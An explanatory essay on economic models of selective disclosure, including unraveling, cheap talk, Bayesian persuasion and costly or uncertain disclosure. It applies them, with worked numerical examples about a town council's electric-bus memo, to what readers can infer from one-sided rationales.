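# Selective disclosure of evidence and what readers can infer from one-sided rationales

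## How is a written rationale like a disclosure of evidence?

Selective disclosure means showing an audience some of one's evidence and withholding the rest. Lawyers do it in court and companies do it in advertisements. Anyone who writes a one-sided case for a decision does it too, often without saying anything false. Since around 1980, economists have studied selective disclosure with models in which a *sender* holds evidence and chooses what to show, and a *receiver* sees that selection, forms a belief and acts on it. Economists use these models to study how much the receiver can infer about the withheld evidence.

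A written rationale is a recommendation together with the reasons for it. It looks like the same situation, with the writer as sender and the reader as receiver. How far the economists' answers apply to rationales depends on how similar the two situations are.

### The clever arguer

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on reasoning, presents a version of the problem without any economics. Someone hires a clever arguer to sell a box that may hold a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave some out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones. But if there are enough signs to pick from, the arguer can make a buyer who takes each one at face value believe almost anything.

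A buyer who can inspect the box on their own starts with a *prior*, the probability of a diamond before seeing any evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the box holds a diamond than if it is empty. Suppose the prior is 50%, and 60% of diamond boxes and 20% of empty ones have a stamp. A stamp then triples the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so the posterior is 75%. Stamps are missing from 40% of diamond boxes and 80% of empty ones, so a missing stamp halves the odds to 1:2, and the posterior is 33%.

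Now the buyer learns about the stamp only through the arguer. If the buyer knows that the arguer has looked for a stamp and would mention one, silence means there is no stamp, and the buyer's belief should drop to 33%. The arguer's strategy is to mention every stamp, and the buyer's is to believe 75% on hearing of one and 33% on hearing nothing. These strategies form an *equilibrium* because neither side gains by switching and the buyer's beliefs fit what the arguer does. A *naive* buyer who hears nothing would stay at 50%.

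Stamps appear on 40% of boxes and raise the buyer's belief from 50% to 75%. On the other 60%, the missing stamp lowers it to 33%, so the average is still 50% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%). *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023), a survey of these models, gives the general result that in any equilibrium the receiver's average posterior equals the prior. An arguer therefore can't raise a rational buyer's belief about every box, because losses on unstamped boxes offset the gains on stamped ones.

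All this assumed that the buyer knew how the arguer decides what to say. Yudkowsky shows how much hangs on that with a coin, which is equally likely to favor heads two to one or tails two to one. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose those flips. Three possible speakers make the point:

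- One speaker settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and would have reported them whatever they were. Each head doubles the odds, giving 8:1, or 89%.
- Another names every head. The listener can then count seven tails, and the odds fall to 1:16, or about 6%.
- A third always names three heads if there are three to name. A coin that favors heads almost always supplies them, but a coin that favors tails does so 70% of the time, so the report lifts the probability only to 59%.

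The words are the same in each case, so a rational listener has to account for who said them and how that speaker chose them when updating their beliefs.

The 59% also bears on a later exchange about whether a hired arguer's case is evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replied to the warning that a case written toward a predetermined conclusion is no evidence for it. dkl9 points out that an arguer with ordinary resources can't put together a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is correlated with truth. That seems right, and the third speaker is an example, because a coin that favors tails leaves that speaker short of heads three times in ten. The strength of the correlation depends on how much material the arguer had to choose from.

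The length of a rationale also matters if the arguer controls it. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener who starts at a probability of one half, raises it while the arguer keeps producing points, and lowers it sharply at the word "Therefore", because no more points will follow.

### Three kinds of model

The theory assumes that the arguer can omit evidence but can't fabricate it. Changing that assumption changes the theory a good deal, so it helps to know which model a given result comes from.

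An arguer is in the situation that models of *verifiable disclosure* describe. In the original model, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them but may not misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. In equilibrium, buyers expect anything the salesman withholds to be unfavorable, and that suspicion can push the salesman into full disclosure. Milgrom also finds that when the salesman can show at most K of the N pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the K most favorable ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tests this capped version in the laboratory, with a few technical changes.

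*Cheap talk* covers claims that nobody can check and that take no expense or effort to make. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the founding model, in which the sender's message in effect tells the receiver only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Communication improves as the two parties' preferences get closer. In the usual worked example, quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the sender would like the receiver's estimate to be 0.05 too high. Even with that small bias, the sender can credibly convey at most whether quality is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. A sender who wants the same "yes" whatever the truth can convey even less. If some phrase worked, the sender would always use it, so the receiver would learn nothing from hearing it. As Little proves, such a sender can't persuade a rational receiver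 at all without something further, such as evidence the receiver can check.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a way of producing evidence. The standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), has a prosecutor who chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. The prior probability of guilt is 30%, and the judge convicts if the probability is at least 50%. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.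 The prosecutor raises the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, without hiding anything from the judge.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits disclosure, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion into one framework with two settings: whether the receiver can verify what the sender says, and how likely it is that the sender has to stick to a plan announced beforehand. With no commitment, verifiable statements give the disclosure model and unverifiable ones give cheap talk. Full commitment with unverifiable statements gives Bayesian persuasion. Most people who write rationales announce no plan, though some do, such as a reviewer who publishes a list of checks before running them and then reports every result. Without that commitment, a typical rationale is a mix of disclosure and cheap talk.

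### From the model to a memo

Suppose a town is deciding whether to lease electric buses. An analyst has run a six-month trial, has ten findings from it, and wants the council to say yes. The council accepts memos with up to three reasons. The analyst writes:

> The town should lease the electric buses. Running costs in the trial were 30% below diesel. A national grant pays for a fifth of the lease. Passengers rated the ride as quieter.

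All of it is true, but the analyst also knows seven facts that would not help the case, including that the buses missed 9 of 60 departures on cold mornings and that the battery runs out before the end of the longest route.

| Disclosure model | Written rationale | Bus memo |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of verifiable evidence | A consideration | "Running costs were 30% below diesel" |
| N, the evidence the sender has | Everything the writer knew or thought of | Ten findings |
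| K, the most the sender can show | The length limit | Three reasons |
| The sender's aim | Getting the reader to accept the recommendation | A vote for the lease |
| The receiver's action | The reader's decision | The council's vote |

K, the limit on how much evidence a sender can disclose, is easy to map onto a written rationale. Farina and colleagues give newspaper column space, the cost of advertising and college application rules as real examples of such limits, along with the receiver's limited capacity to take in information. This last limit applies even to a writer with no official word limit, because readers eventually stop reading.

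N is harder for the receiver to know. Farina and colleagues assume that both sides know it, partly to keep their experiment clean, but they grant that in practice the receiver often doesn't. A council member who has never run a bus trial has little idea whether the analyst had four findings or forty. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) attributes much of the receiver's difficulty to this problem, because a receiver who can't verify how much data the sender saw, or whether the sender left any out, learns less from the data disclosed.

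N is not always fixed before writing starts. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender can keep running further experiments in private, and the receiver sees one of these only if the sender discloses its outcome. A writer can do much the same by thinking up reasons until three good ones appear.

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) probably has the model closest to a written rationale. In it, an expert knows a set of arguments, each favoring one of two options, and can truthfully reveal any of them. The decision maker can verify each revealed argument but not how many the expert knows, so the expert can't prove that the list is complete. The decision maker also doesn't know whether the expert is honest or is pushing one option. Dziuda's examples include a doctor recommending a treatment and an academic who reports real results selectively.

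Even so, the comparison is imperfect, mainly because many reasons are matters of judgment. The council can check the 30% against fuel receipts. If the analyst had written that electric buses "would suit the character of the town", the council would have nothing to check, and the claim would be cheap talk from someone who wants a yes regardless. Many reasons fall between these two. Little notes that persuasive speech often has the form "here is why you should do what I want", and that a listener can partly test such a claim by seeing whether the argument holds together. On Little's reading, the lessons of the disclosure models still hold when checking is imperfect or burdensome, which supports applying them to the memo's figures more than to its judgments.

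Readers also bring knowledge of their own. In the simplest models, the receiver has only a prior and whatever the sender shows. But a council member who has tried to start a car in January may think of cold mornings unprompted, so the analyst gains very little by leaving the subject out. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. Someone who already knows the strongest points on both sides has no reason to infer hidden ones, and should give the new fact its ordinary weight. Readers who hear only one side of an unfamiliar question most need to think about what the writer left out.

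Reasons also differ in weight and overlap in content, whereas Dziuda treats all arguments as equal in weight and Farina and colleagues treat pieces of evidence as independent given the truth. Three reasons that all amount to "it is cheaper" are closer to one reason, and a reader who counts them as three will overestimate the support for the conclusion even if the writer left nothing out.

### Concealment and selection

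The analyst's memo has no visible hole in it. Suppose instead that the council sends out a form with three headings, and everyone knows that the trial measured exactly those three things. The analyst returns this:

> The town should lease the electric buses.
> Running costs: 30% below diesel.
> Reliability: no entry.
> Range: no entry.

Both versions leave out the cold mornings and the long route, but the reader's position differs between them. On the form, N and K are both three, and the analyst has shown less than the form allowed, which is *concealment*. The council can see the two blanks, knows the analyst has the numbers, and can ask why the analyst left them out.

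In the open memo, the analyst had ten findings (N = 10) and room for three (K = 3), and used all the space. This is *selection*, which means filling the available space with the best items from a larger pool. The memo has no unused space to raise suspicion, since even a fair analyst would have had to leave out seven findings. If the council knows there were ten and assumes the analyst chose the strongest three, it can conclude that the other seven are no more favorable than the weakest of those three. They could be slightly less favorable or disastrous. If the council doesn't know there were ten, it can't draw even that conclusion.

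When senders have more evidence, they shift from concealing it toward selecting which pieces to show. Farina and colleagues found this in a laboratory experiment with the same values of N and K as the two bus memos. Senders who held three pieces of evidence and could show three showed, on average, 63% of what they were allowed to. Senders who held ten and could show three showed 95%.

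## Why would a skeptical reader force a writer to reveal everything?

In 1981 Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, published arguments that a council can't keep assuming reliability and range were about average when a form comes back with both left blank. An analyst with poor figures would exploit that assumption by leaving them blank. A council that allows for this should end up taking a blank to mean the worst possible figure, so an analyst who expects that reading is better off filling in any figure that isn't the worst. Economists call this argument *unraveling*.

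### The argument with five grades

Suppose the bus trial ends with a single grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five are equally likely beforehand. The analyst holds a certificate showing the grade and can attach it to the memo or leave it off, but can't alter it. The council knows the analyst has the certificate. It will spend a million dollars on buses for each point of the grade it expects, and the analyst wants the largest possible budget.

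If the council takes a missing certificate to mean an average grade, it expects a 3 and spends 3 million. Analysts with a 4 or a 5 can get more by attaching the certificate, so only those with a 1, 2 or 3 leave it out. Those grades average 2, so the council is spending too much on analysts who stay silent. Once it lowers its estimate to 2, an analyst with a 3 also gains by disclosing. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an analyst with a 2 discloses too.

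| Grades behind a missing certificate | Budget if the council expects their average | Analysts who gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 million | Those with a 4 or a 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 million | Those with a 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 million | Those with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 million | None |

An analyst with a grade of 1 gets 1 million with or without the certificate and may well leave it off, but the council knows the grade either way.

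These rounds are steps of reasoning, so a council can go through all of them before it opens the memo, even if it has never dealt with the analyst. On a scale of 1 to 100, the silent group shrinks seven times before only the 1 is left, compared with three times here.

Other accounts start with the firm that has the best news. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), that firm discloses its news, so silence can't mean the best news. If the firm with the second-best news stayed silent, it would be grouped only with firms that have worse news, so it discloses too. The same reasoning applies to each firm down the line, so this argument also ends in full disclosure.

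### What Grossman and Milgrom each proved

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who knows a product's quality and wants the highest possible price from buyers who don't know it. The seller can make any true statement about the quality, however vague, or say nothing. Grossman deliberately chose a setting that favors hiding information, with only one seller, who has no lasting relationship with the buyers or with anyone they might talk to. If many sellers competed, it would be fairly obvious that the good ones would set themselves apart from the bad ones. Grossman proved that even the lone seller gets exactly the price buyers would pay if they knew the quality.

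In Milgrom's model, the price is fixed, the buyer chooses how much to buy, and the salesman earns a commission that grows with the quantity. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the buyer purchases the same amount as they would after seeing all the salesman's data. The salesman might still withhold a detail, but only one that would not change the purchase.

Milgrom's result needs a stricter definition of equilibrium than the usual one, Nash equilibrium. Suppose the buyer resolves to buy the same amount whatever the salesman reports. The salesman then has no reason to report anything useful, and the buyer, who hears nothing useful, has no reason to buy a different amount. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Milgrom calls it unnatural because a buyer who did receive precise data would want to use it. The stricter definition, *sequential equilibrium*, requires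 the buyer to act in their own interest after any report, including reports the salesman never makes.

Milgrom remarks in a footnote that the proof is essentially the same as Grossman's. For rationales, the more important difference is what the writer knows. Grossman's seller knows the answer, like the analyst with the certificate. Milgrom's salesman has a collection of findings that bear on the answer, as do most people who write rationales. Even if such a writer discloses everything, the reader remains uncertain about the answer, though no more so than the writer.

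### Why no silent group survives

An analyst with a grade of 4 can always attach the certificate and get 4 million, so in equilibrium that analyst gets at least 4 million. The same is true of every other grade, so no budget falls below its grade. Because the council's beliefs are right on average, the budgets average 3 million across the five grades, the same as the grades themselves. No budget can be above its grade either, because that would raise the average above 3 million.

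Milgrom's general version has the same structure. In it, θ is the product's quality, x is all the data the salesman holds, and r(x) is what he reports. The buyer's estimate of quality is E[θ | x] after seeing all the data and E[θ | r(x)] after seeing only the report.

1. For every x, E[θ | r(x)] is at least as high as E[θ | x]. Otherwise the salesman would sell more by showing everything.
2. Averaged over all the data the salesman might hold, both estimates equal the buyer's prior estimate.
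3. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are equal, the two are equal. So the report leaves the buyer with the same estimate as the full data would.

The second step uses the constraint that stopped the clever arguer from raising a rational buyer's belief about every box.

The result also follows from considering any group of writers who stay silent. The reader treats each of them as having the group's average evidence. Unless their evidence is all equally good, someone has better evidence than the average and gains by disclosing it. Once that writer discloses, the average falls, and the same argument applies to those who are still silent. Grossman makes the point in terms of profit. A vague statement can raise the price of a bad product only if the seller would say the same about a good one, but a seller with a good product would earn more by being precise.

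### Assuming the worst

By the end of this process the reader holds a *skeptical belief*: they assume that whatever the writer left out is as unfavorable as the disclosed evidence allows. In these models, the reader reaches this belief by working out which writers would find it worthwhile to stay silent, so it doesn't require a suspicious temperament. Grossman stresses that buyers can reach it without any experience of the seller.

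*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two claims that skepticism supports. The weaker claim is that full disclosure is *an* equilibrium, because a writer gains nothing by concealing evidence if the reader assumes the worst about anything missing. The stronger claim is that full disclosure is the *only* equilibrium outcome, because any group of writers who stay silent includes someone who would rather be distinguished from the rest.

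The council's skeptical belief matters even if no analyst ever tests it. If every analyst attaches the certificate, the council never sees a memo without one. But an analyst with a 2 still attaches it because of what the council would conclude if it were missing.

The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a closed box that could hold anything from no apples to 100. If the label says there are at least six apples, skeptical buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty.

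The same reasoning applies if the analyst writes that the grade is "2, 4 or 5". An analyst with a 5 would have said so. With the 5 ruled out, an analyst with a 4 would also have done better to be exact, so the grade must be 2. A skeptical reader therefore assumes the least favorable value that the statement allows. Silence allows any grade from 1 to 5, so the reader infers a 1. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), the sender can also make any true statement, precise or vague, so a skeptical reader can treat a single interested party the same way.

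In the bus trial, 51 of the 60 departures on cold mornings (85%) ran. If the analyst writes that "at least four in five" ran, a skeptical council takes this to mean 80%. If the analyst omits the figure and the council knows the analyst has it, the council assumes that no bus ran. In both cases, the analyst would do better to give the true figure, even though it is embarrassing.

### What the proof depends on

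Unraveling is a strong result, and it relies on a long list of conditions.

| Condition | What it would mean for a rationale |
|---|---|
| The writer surely has the evidence, and the reader knows this | The council knows that the analyst measured reliability on cold mornings, so the analyst can't pass for someone who never looked. |
| Showing the evidence is free | Adding a finding takes no money or effort and carries no side effects, such as exposing a supplier's confidential prices. |
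| The writer can't fake the evidence | The council can check every reason in the memo, as it can with fuel receipts. |
| The writer can show all of it | Neither a word limit nor an impatient reader stops the analyst from giving all ten findings. |
| The reader knows which way the writer leans | The council knows that the analyst wants the lease, and so knows which findings the analyst would have been glad to report. |
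| The reader's response rises with belief | Any improvement in the council's opinion of the buses gets the analyst something more, such as a larger order. |
| The reader is skeptical, and the writer knows it | The council treats a missing finding as the worst it could be, and the analyst writes the memo expecting this. |

Few real rationales meet all seven conditions. A writer may never have looked into the matter, may find it expensive to publish the answer, or may run out of room, and any of these could innocently explain the silence. Grossman states that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) note that the original result is about someone *known* to have information, and they list more than a dozen later papers that add features that prevent this result.

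The first condition also requires the reader to know what to ask about. Grossman notes that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can simply ask for them, but a house can have so many kinds of defect that a buyer may not know what to ask. Similarly, a council that has never thought about battery range won't notice that the memo omits it. Milgrom's model avoids the problem by assuming that the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom concedes is extreme. An analyst could end a memo with that sentence, but it's hard to see how the council would check it.

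Grossman suggests that a warranty may partly substitute for evidence the reader can't check. A lawyer can't easily prove their skill to a client, but can offer to charge 1,000 dollars for a lost case and 10,000 for a won one. The offer is credible because both sides will see how the case turns out. Grossman proves that if buyers dislike risk and can't affect the outcome themselves, they will be as suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover as of one who stays silent. The bus analyst could get the supplier to pay the town for every missed departure. This helps with predictions the town can later check, but not with claims about the town's character.

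### When the reader can only say yes or no

The sixth condition fails in the bus case as it stands, because a council voting on a lease has only two responses, and a slightly better opinion of the buses may not change its vote. In the example with five grades, the council adjusted its budget to every change in its estimate. Milgrom's buyer similarly buys until one more unit would not be worth its price, so he buys a little more whenever the expected quality rises. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows more generally that full disclosure is the only possible outcome if the sender can prove any true fact and always wants a higher response, and if each extra unit is worth less to the receiver than the one before.

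Suppose the council approves the lease whenever it expects a grade of at least 2.5. If no analyst ever attaches a certificate, the council learns nothing from silence, so it expects a 3 and approves. Even an analyst with a 5 gets the lease without showing anything, so no analyst has a reason to disclose. The council therefore approves leases for buses graded 1 and 2 that it would have turned down had it seen the certificate. Its belief is still correct, because the grades of the silent analysts' buses do average 3.

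Vague statements can survive in the same way. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) makes essentially one change to Milgrom's model, which is to give the receiver a limited number of possible actions. In one example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller profits only by selling the product bundled with an add-on, and the buyer takes the bundle only if the expected quality is at least 0.75. The seller can announce "at least 0.5" whenever that is true. Quality averages 0.75 in those cases, just enough for the buyer to accept. The seller therefore sells the bundle half the time, rather than the quarter of the time it would sell if the buyer always knew the exact quality.

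Grossman's apple buyers would take "at least 0.5" to mean 0.5, because a seller with better goods would earn more by making a stronger claim. Here, a seller whose goods have a quality of 0.9 already makes the sale and gains nothing by revealing the exact quality.

Too much flexibility on the reader's side can also remove the reward for disclosure. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much they value a product. A buyer who proves that it's worth 500 dollars to them can expect to be charged 500 dollars, and so gains nothing. Such a buyer would rather stay in a group whose members the seller can't tell apart. Ali and colleagues show that in a broad class of such cases, the sender can do almost as well as someone who committed to the best disclosure plan in advance, like the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion. The same problem could arise with a written rationale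 that's part of a negotiation, for instance when a department justifies its budget request to an office that will grant only the minimum the department proves it needs.

With a yes-or-no vote, full disclosure is still possible, but it now depends on what analysts expect the council to do. If they expect it to reject any memo without a certificate, those with a 3, 4 or 5 will attach theirs. The memos without certificates then come only from analysts with a 1 or a 2, and the council is right to reject them. If analysts expect the council to approve memos without certificates, they can all leave theirs out, and the council is right to approve. Both patterns are equilibria, so a council that wants to see the certificate should say, before the analyst writes the memo, that it will treat a missing one as a 1.

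## When does silence stay ambiguous to a rational reader?

Unraveling requires the reader to know that the writer has the evidence. Otherwise, an analyst with a bad result can pass for one with no result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out the standard model of this to explain why managers often withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price, even though releasing them wouldn't affect the firm's later earnings. In the model, shareholders who hear nothing can't be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

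### Hiding among the uninformed

Suppose 120 towns each have an analyst test a bus, and each bus has a reliability score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. A recorder logs the score but fails in a quarter of the trials. An analyst whose recorder works can attach the printout or leave it off. An analyst whose recorder fails has nothing to attach and can't prove that it failed. Each town's council spends in proportion to the score it expects.

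If the councils assume a missing printout means an average score of 0.5, then 45 of the 90 analysts with printouts gain by omitting them. Those 45 average 0.25. The 30 buses with failed recorders still average 0.5, so the whole silent group averages 0.35. Once the councils lower their estimate to 0.35, analysts with scores between 0.35 and 0.5 start to disclose. Another round lowers the average to just above one third, where it settles.

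With a cutoff of one third, 30 analysts hide scores that average one sixth, and another 30 have no score. The silent group of 60 averages exactly one third, so no analyst gains by switching. In the example with five grades, the better analysts kept leaving the silent group until only the worst remained. Here, the 30 analysts without scores can't leave, and they keep the group's average up.

To get the general formula, let q be the probability that the writer has the evidence, and let x be the score below which informed writers stay silent. Uninformed writers are a share 1 − q of all writers and average 1/2. Silent informed writers are a share qx and average x/2. The reader's estimate after silence is therefore

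[(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx].

In equilibrium this must equal x, because a writer at the cutoff has to be indifferent between showing the score and hiding it. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives the cutoff from the same condition. Multiplying out gives qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

x* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

| Probability that the writer has the score (q) | Reader's estimate after silence (x*) | Memos without a score | Share of those that hide one |
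|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the estimate approaches zero and the model becomes the one Grossman and Milgrom studied. The convergence is slow, so even if only one recorder in a hundred fails, one memo in ten comes without a score.

For scores that are not uniform, Jung and Kwon's version of the condition balances two effects on the reader's estimate after silence. Uninformed writers raise it because their average score is above the cutoff, and writers who are hiding something lower it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a short proof that only one estimate can balance the two. If there were two equilibria, every writer would do at least as well in the one with the higher estimate after silence, and some would do better. That is impossible because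 a rational reader's estimates must average to the prior in both.

Writers who hide bad scores gain at the expense of writers who have no score to show. An analyst hiding a 0.1 gets the budget for a bus rated 0.33. An analyst whose recorder failed gets the same budget, although that bus deserves 0.5 on average. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* similarly finds that when the amount of data varies, senders with little data face doubt even when they are truthful.

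Bad news from outside can also end silence later. Suppose an analyst with a score of 0.25 has kept quiet, and the council then learns from the manufacturer that the bus can't score above 0.3. The same calculation on a range of 0 to 0.3 puts the estimate after silence at 0.1, so the analyst now gains by producing the printout. Jung and Kwon point out that a manager who answers outside bad news by showing that things are less bad than feared must have been withholding the information.

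### A missing objection

A council faces much the same problem when an analyst's memo doesn't mention an objection. The analyst may have found that the objection holds and left it out, or may never have thought about it. Suppose the council thinks there is a 50% chance that the buses struggle on cold mornings, and that an analyst who checked would report a good result and omit a bad one. If there is a 75% chance that the analyst checked, the memo will not mention cold mornings in any of the bad cases or in a quarter of the good ones. Silence then raises the probability of a problem from 50% to 80%. It raises it to 57% if the chance of a check is only 25%, and to 100% if the council is sure the analyst checked.

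So silence should only partly lower the reader's confidence in the writer's case, and by more when the writer was likely to have looked for the objection. Silence about an objection that any competent analyst would check is nearly as bad as an admission, while silence about an obscure one means little. The council can also make the analyst more likely to look, for example by writing cold-weather tests into the contract.

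The model takes q as given, but a writer may decide whether to look. With the bus scores, a biased writer does better by looking than by avoiding it. When councils expect 0.33 after silence, an analyst without a score gets 0.33. One who looks in private gets the score itself if it is higher and 0.33 otherwise, which averages 0.56. If checking is easy, a reader should therefore be less ready to believe that a biased writer never checked.

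### Readers who expect more evidence

In the table, the reader's estimate after silence falls as q rises, partly because silence from a better-informed writer is more likely to be concealment. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) isolates this effect by holding the cutoff fixed. It's obvious what it means for a reader to expect more evidence when the evidence is a single score, but less obvious when a writer might have witness statements, measurements, both or neither. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) gives a definition that covers these cases.

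An analyst with a cost figure and a range test can withhold the test and pass for an analyst with only the cost figure, but not the other way around. One reader expects more evidence than another if, for every such pair of writers, the first reader's odds on the writer with more evidence are at least as high as the second reader's. In symbols, if t can pass for t′, and the two readers assign probabilities f and g, then f(t)/f(t′) is at least g(t)/g(t′).

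Rappoport proves that a reader who expects more evidence in this sense responds no more favorably to any writer than one who expects less, whatever the reader's own preferences. Conversely, if both readers consider the same writers possible and even one pair violates the ratio condition, then for some decision the reader might face, some writer would do better with the reader who expects more evidence. When a game has several equilibria, the theorem applies to the one that is best for the reader.

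A reader who comes to expect more findings on average won't necessarily find silence more suspicious. For example, a reader might first think that zero, one and two findings are equally likely, and later think the probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%. The expected number rises from 1 to 1.3, but one finding becomes less likely relative to none. If the writers with something to hide are mostly those with a single finding, silence now looks less suspicious.

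An earlier version, Rappoport (2018), in *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, has an example with numbers. An entrepreneur tests new software and reports to an investor, who provides funding equal to the product's expected value. There are four possible outcomes, which the investor at first thinks equally likely:

- The test is unusable, and the product is worth 3 on average.
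- The test shows that ordinary users can't work the software, and the product is worth 0.
- The engineers find the same problem and add a tutorial that partly fixes it, so the product is worth 1.
- The software does better than expected and is worth 5.

The entrepreneur discloses only the last of these and otherwise claims that the test was unusable. The investor knows this and responds to the claim with funding of 4/3, the average of 3, 0 and 1. Then the investor learns that the engineers are better than expected, and revises the four probabilities to 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. An unusable test is now less likely, which makes the excuse less believable, but a tutorial is now more likely relative to an unfixed problem, which makes the average failure less bad. The first effect is larger, so funding falls to 1. (Rappoport prints 6/5, but these probabilities give 1.) By the theorem, funding could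 not have risen, whatever values the investor placed on the four outcomes.

Rappoport connects the theorem with the "CSI effect", citing a 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. On this account, a prosecutor should prefer jurors who expect little forensic evidence to exist. By the same reasoning, a writer who selects evidence benefits from being thought honest, because an honest writer's silence has an innocent explanation and the reader can't tell it apart from a selective writer's silence.

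### When showing evidence is costly

In a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, the reader knows that the writer has the evidence, but disclosing it has a drawback for the writer. The usual example is a firm whose competitors can use whatever it publishes. Someone writing a rationale might have to spend time documenting a finding, or might annoy a supplier by revealing its prices.

Suppose every bus analyst has a score, and disclosing it costs 0.3 in the same units. If analysts with scores below x stay silent, the council expects a silent analyst's score to be x/2. An analyst at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so x − 0.3 = x/2, which makes the cutoff 0.6 and the council's estimate after silence 0.3. An analyst with a score of 0.55 has an above-average bus but stays silent, because disclosing would net only 0.25. In lecture slides on the model, Zhu makes the same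 point about traders, who can't tell whether a firm is withholding bad news or good news that isn't worth the cost of disclosing.

In both this model and Dye's, nobody ever discloses evidence below a cutoff, but firms often announce bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues account for this in *Random Disclosure Costs* by letting the cost of disclosure vary from writer to writer, with only the writer knowing what it is. Their model contains the older ones as special cases. A cost of zero for everyone gives unraveling, and a fixed positive cost gives Verrecchia's model. A cost that is zero for some writers and infinite for the rest gives Dye's model, because having no evidence is equivalent to being unable to show it.

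Suppose half the analysts can disclose for free and half pay 0.3, and the council doesn't know which are which. The council's estimate after silence is then 0.21. Analysts with no cost disclose any score above 0.21, and the others disclose only scores above 0.51, so one analyst may report a 0.25 while another withholds a 0.5. If everyone instead paid a known cost of 0.15, the same average, the cutoff would be 0.3 and nobody would report a 0.25. Here, uncertainty about costs leads some analysts to disclose low scores they would otherwise withhold, but it lowers the overall share who disclose from 70% to 64%.

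Writers in this example still withhold scores below 0.21. Such scores are disclosed only if some writers benefit from disclosure itself, perhaps because they would face a lawsuit for keeping quiet. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost of disclosure be negative. They fitted the model to 19,060 firm-years of data on whether managers issued earnings forecasts. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations better than analysts had expected, but many were worse. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Taken literally, those figures imply that disclosure had a negative cost in about a third of cases. The estimate assumes that costs are normally distributed and unrelated to the news. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if costs and news are correlated, the data are not enough to determine the costs.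 The evidence that costs vary widely is therefore better than the evidence for any particular figure.

A positive disclosure cost doesn't always produce silence, either. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which very bad outcomes are common enough that, for any cutoff at or below the middle of the distribution, the silent writers average exactly one point below it. A writer at the cutoff then gains a full point by disclosing. If the cost is less than one point, no cutoff is stable and everyone discloses. A reader who fears that an omission could hide a disaster puts this kind of pressure on writers to disclose.

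*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) derives full disclosure under small disclosure costs in another way, by assuming that readers take in what they read imperfectly. A reader who skims can't quite distinguish a mediocre finding from a good one, so a writer with a mediocre finding gains by disclosing it. With larger costs, the model usually has two equilibria. In the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. Writers will pay the higher cost only if disclosing is worth more, and it is worth more when only those with terrible news stay silent.

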